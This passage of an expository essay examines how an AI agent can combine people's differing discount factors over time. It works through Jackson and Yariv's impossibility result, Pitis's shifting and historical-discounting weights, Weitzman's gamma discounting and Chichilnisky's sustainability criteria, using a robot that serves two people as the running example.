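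Economists reached a similar impasse earlier. Jackson and Yariv describe a couple, Constantine and Patience, whose daily discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8 and who each get the full value of whatever they choose together. Offered 10 units today or 15 tomorrow, they take the 10, because its combined present value is 20 and that of the 15 is 19.5. If both offers come a day later, the combined values are 13 and 13.35, so they choose to wait for the 15.

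Jackson and Yariv prove that any method of combining preferences must be inconsistent in this way if it respects unanimous choices and doesn't let one person decide everything. Weighted sums always produce a bias towards the present. If people's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a benefit t steps away is 1/(1 + t), which is the hyperbolic curve with k = 1. Majority voting can instead produce cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In a laboratory experiment in which people chose on behalf of others with different discount factors, three-quarters showed a bias towards the present and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent.

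Millner and Heal (2016) reply in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that the proof also assumes time invariance, meaning that the group ranks future plans the same way whatever the date. Time consistency means only that the group sticks to its plan. A single exponential discounter has both properties, so they are easy to confuse. A group whose members have different discount factors can have either property, but not both, unless one member decides everything.

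Millner and Heal also argue that the experiment didn't test time consistency, because participants made one-off choices between fixed options and nobody asked them later whether they wanted to change their minds. They cite Abi Adams and colleagues' 2014 study of actual household spending, which rejected a model with one shared discount factor and fixed weights but found considerable support for one in which the weight on each spouse changes over time.

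Another response is to keep the fixed weights and plan around the reversals. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (2023) applies this idea to a group deciding when to stop something. An equilibrium is a plan that no later decision-maker would want to abandon, given what the others will do. Such a plan is useful when today's choice limits tomorrow's, but it wouldn't help Ben in the simple robot example. A robot that foresaw its own behaviour would still entertain Ann every day, since working today wouldn't make it more likely to work tomorrow.

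### Weights that move towards the patient

Pitis's solution is to let the weights change. At every step, each person's weight is multiplied by their own discount factor:

new weight = old weight × own discount factor / γ

Here γ is the combined discount factor. Dividing everyone's weight by γ doesn't change today's ranking, so we can ignore it for now. If Ann and Ben both start with a weight of 1, tomorrow they have 0.5 and 0.9. A day of play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a day of work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the robot works, as it planned to. Millner and Heal had derived the same weights for groups of people seven years earlier.

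The rewards are no longer Markovian, because the value of a day of play now depends on the past. Thirty days with two choices each have more than a billion possible histories, but the rule only has to track one extra number per person. If the discount factors are constant, it only has to track how much time has passed.

When the robot planned afresh every day, Ann got all of its time, but under this rule she gets only the first day and Ben gets the rest. After ten days, her weight relative to Ben's is (0.5/0.9)¹⁰, or about 0.0028, so a benefit to her would have to be about 357 times as large as one to Ben to count equally. The shift is slower when people's discount rates are closer. If one person discounts at 3 per cent a year and another at 1.5 per cent, the first person's weight relative to the second's is still almost half its starting value after fifty years.

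Millner and Heal defend this outcome with a story about twins who inherit a fortune at 60. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient, and a planner gives each half. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of hers. A planner who ignored the past would split the remaining money equally again, giving Ada some of Bertha's savings. Most people would find that unfair to Bertha. Letting the weights shift is equivalent to keeping them fixed and counting each sister's benefits from the day of the inheritance, including those she has already enjoyed.

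This is convincing for the twins, but Ann's weight falls whether or not she has enjoyed anything. Suppose the robot can't entertain her until ten days after it arrives. A day of play then has a weighted value of 0.0005, compared with 0.105 for a day of work, even though she hasn't been entertained yet. When day ten comes, Ann cares about it as much as she did about the first day. A defender of the rule can reply that she cared this little about day ten when the robot arrived, but it isn't obvious why her earlier attitude should take priority over her current one.

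The starting date also matters more than it should. It is natural to count benefits from the date of an inheritance, but the date a robot is delivered has no moral importance, and resetting the robot to factory settings would give Ann her full weight back.

Dividing the robot's time equally at the start would avoid some of these problems. Ann could use her hours early and Ben could save his, and she would keep her share until she used it. This doesn't work for decisions that affect them both, such as how warm to keep the house. For those, Ecoffet and Lehman's voting method might help. Each moral theory gets an equal budget of votes to use over time, and its votes are weighted by the designer's confidence in the theory. If Ann and Ben had such budgets, she would probably use most of her votes early, but she would keep any she hadn't used. Ecoffet and Lehman set every discount factor to 1 in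 their experiments, so this is only a prediction. They found that the voting was often unstable and could never choose a compromise that was nobody's favourite.

Benthall and Shekman explain that trustees and company directors with several beneficiaries have a legal duty of impartiality, which forbids favouritism and self-interest but allows them to weigh beneficiaries' interests unequally. Directors may also change the weight they give to different shareholders as circumstances change. A weight that falls by a rule fixed in advance could meet that standard more easily than one that the robot's manufacturer could adjust to please whoever pays.

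### Averaging discount rates

The same arithmetic appears when one planner is unsure which discount rate is right. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, considers a planner who doesn't know what return investments will earn in the distant future. He argues that the planner should average the discount factors, not the rates. Suppose 1 and 7 per cent a year are equally likely:

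| Delay (years) | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Equivalent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.508 | 0.707 | 3.5% |
| 100 | 0.370 | 0.001 | 0.185 | 1.7% |
| 500 | 0.007 | almost 0 | 0.003 | 1.1% |

Averaging the rates would give 4 per cent. At that rate, a benefit a century away would have a weight of 0.02, about a ninth of the weight in the table. At long delays the possibility of 7 per cent adds almost nothing to the average weight, so the equivalent rate falls towards the lowest rate.

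Low rates dominate Weitzman's average for the same reason that Ben comes to dominate Ann, but the justification is different. Suppose the robot has either a 50 or a 90 per cent chance of surviving each day, and Ann and Ben at first think the two equally likely. If it still works after ten days, the odds that the lower figure is right have fallen to 0.003, because a robot with that chance would almost certainly have failed by then. That evidence justifies giving the lower figure less weight. But if Ann is simply impatient, ten days without a breakdown are no evidence about whether her preferences should count.

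Weitzman's later paper *Gamma Discounting* (2001) blurs the difference between disagreement about future returns and disagreement about how much future people matter. He surveyed 2,160 economists about the right discount rate and showed that, even if each believes in a constant rate, the spread of their opinions makes the combined rate fall over time. Later data can show who was right about future returns. But averaging opinions about how much future people matter is a political compromise, and somebody has to justify giving each economist an equal vote.

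Gollier (2016), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, objects that no standard social preference, meaning one that adds up discounted expected utility, generally supports Weitzman's rule. By then Britain, France and Norway were already using the rule to evaluate long-term policies. The objection is to this way of calculating falling discount rates, and there may be other reasons to use them.

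The complete takeover by the most patient party also depends on exponential discounting. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2016) shows that if a planner is unsure which hyperbolic curve is right, the far-future rate approaches the weighted harmonic mean of the possible values of k. If k is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1, that mean is about 0.18. The steeper curve keeps about a tenth of the weight of the flatter one however long the delay. An impatient hyperbolic discounter would therefore always keep some influence on a plan made today, though people who discount this way already have trouble sticking to their own plans.

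### Letting old preferences fade

A dynamically consistent plan serves the preferences of the people present when it began, which is a bigger problem when others later take their place. Millner and Heal imagine a country that discovers enough oil to last for generations. Some citizens want to spend the money soon, while others want to save most of it for their descendants. Millner and Heal expect each generation to decide again according to its own mixture of views, because earlier citizens no longer have a vote. Pitis similarly argues that people today shouldn't be bound by their ancestors' preferences. Dynamic consistency would bind them, because it requires every later decision to follow the preferences held at the first step.

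Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which the weights change according to

new weight = η × (old weight × own discount factor / γ) + (1 − η) × fresh weight

The fresh weight is what the person would get if planning started again today, and η, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much the past matters. Setting η = 1 gives the earlier rule, and with η = 0 the robot starts again every day. If γ is 0.9 and η is 0.95, Ann's weight falls to about a tenth of Ben's and stays there. The robot still entertains her once and then works, but it would now spend another day on her if that gave her a benefit about six times as large as a day of play. If η is 0.5, her weight never falls far enough for the robot to start work.

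The combined discount factor γ now affects the result, because the fresh weights aren't divided by it. If γ is 1 instead of 0.9, Ann ends up with more than a quarter of Ben's weight instead of a tenth. Pitis treats the choice of γ as an open normative question and warns against accepting a value just because it seems to work.

Pitis also tests what happens when tastes change. Over the first ten steps, the agent gradually stops valuing daily play and comes to value playing once every ten steps:

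| η | What the agent does | Value by the first step's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then once every 10 | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then once every 10 | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays once every 10 | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays once every 10 | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

At η = 0.98, the first decision-maker gets 99.9 per cent of the best possible value, and the new taste eventually has an effect. But the change in taste is complete by step 10, and the agent doesn't play again until after step 50. Anyone who shares the new taste but is served only between those steps gets no benefit from the later play. A lower η would help them but give the first decision-maker less value.

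Historical discounting gives up full dynamic consistency, so Ben can no longer rely completely on a long plan. The fresh weights may eventually lead the robot to abandon it. A simpler method, which Pitis calls N-step commitment, follows one plan for N steps and then resets the weights. Ben would know exactly how long he could rely on the plan, but the robot would return to entertaining Ann on every Nth day.

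### Putting several discount factors into an agent

Work since 2024 has mostly produced tools that could be applied to this problem rather than direct replies to Pitis. Many researchers still avoid the problem by giving every objective the same discount factor, which makes fixed weights consistent. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) defines its objectives this way. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) gives each objective its own discount factor and counts all the returns from the start of a task.

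Counting from the start favours "play once, then work" over the other plans in the first table, but the agent must be able to carry it out. An agent that sees only the present state can't, because every day looks the same to it. A language-model agent can usually read a record of its earlier actions, which may be enough for it to follow the plan.

*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a general way to keep such a record. It adds a summary of past rewards to the state, so that ordinary learning algorithms can pursue objectives that are not simple sums. For all the objectives the paper considers, the summary stays small no matter how long the task is, much like the one number per person in Pitis's rule. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) keeps the state and rewards the same but changes how the rewards are combined, for example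 by taking their maximum instead of their discounted sum. This can change which policy is best even in a toy problem. A designer could therefore favor Ann or Ben by choosing how to combine rewards, without changing either person's weight.

### Generations without end

When the future has no last generation, a discounted sum can also rank futures without regard to what happens to most of the people in them. Chichilnisky (1997), in *What Is Sustainable Development?*, calls an objective a dictatorship of the present if, whenever it ranks one future above another, there is some generation after which no change in benefits could reverse the ranking. If benefits per generation have an upper limit, every discounted sum fits this definition, however close γ is to 1, because all the generations after some point together carry too little weight to change the choice.

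A long-run average, such as the average-reward objective in reinforcement learning, has the opposite fault. It is unaffected by what happens to any finite number of generations, so Chichilnisky calls it a dictatorship of the future.

Her solution is to add the discounted sum and the long-run level together. Suppose a society can use up a forest, which gives each of the first 100 generations a benefit of 1 and every later generation 0.2, or preserve it, which gives every generation 0.8. At γ = 0.95 per generation, with the discount weights scaled to add up to 1, the discounted sum is 0.995 for using the forest up and 0.8 for preserving it. The long-run level is 0.2 for using it up and 0.8 for preserving it. If the long-run level makes up more than about a quarter of the objective, the society should preserve the forest.

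The combined objective may have no best plan if damage is reversible. Using more of the forest now raises the discounted part, and delaying the forest's recovery by another generation doesn't change the long-run level. It is therefore always worth postponing the recovery again, like the health programme in Keeler and Cretin's paradox. In Chichilnisky's model of a renewable resource, a best plan exists only if the discount rate falls towards zero over time.

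With infinitely many generations, giving each one equal weight conflicts with the Pareto principle, under which a change is an improvement if it helps someone and hurts nobody. Suppose odd-numbered generations get 1 unit each and even-numbered ones get nothing. If generation 2 then gets a unit as well, the new future is better by the Pareto principle. But in both futures, infinitely many generations get 1 and infinitely many get 0, so we can rearrange the first to look exactly like the second. If generations have equal weight, it doesn't matter which one gets what, so the two futures must be equally good.

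The robot example has a milder version of this conflict. If we treat each day as a separate decision-maker and average the days' values over an endless run, the robot would score 3.00 by always working. Playing on the first day raises that day's value to 3.20 without lowering the value of any later day, but a single day has no effect on the average. Pitis's historical discounting keeps this gain if η is high enough.

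A weaker kind of equal treatment, which lets only a finite number of generations swap places, is compatible with the Pareto principle. But Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no numerical score satisfies both, a serious obstacle for an AI system trained to maximise a number. Some rankings without a score satisfy both, but the usual ones leave many pairs of futures unranked. Asheim adds that maximising an undiscounted sum may require endless growth, which is unfair to the poorer generations that come first. He also says that always favouring the worst-off generation may keep everyone poor.

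If the number of generations is fixed at N, the conflict disappears, because each generation can have a weight of 1/N. But N is then a cut-off horizon, so generations after N have no weight.
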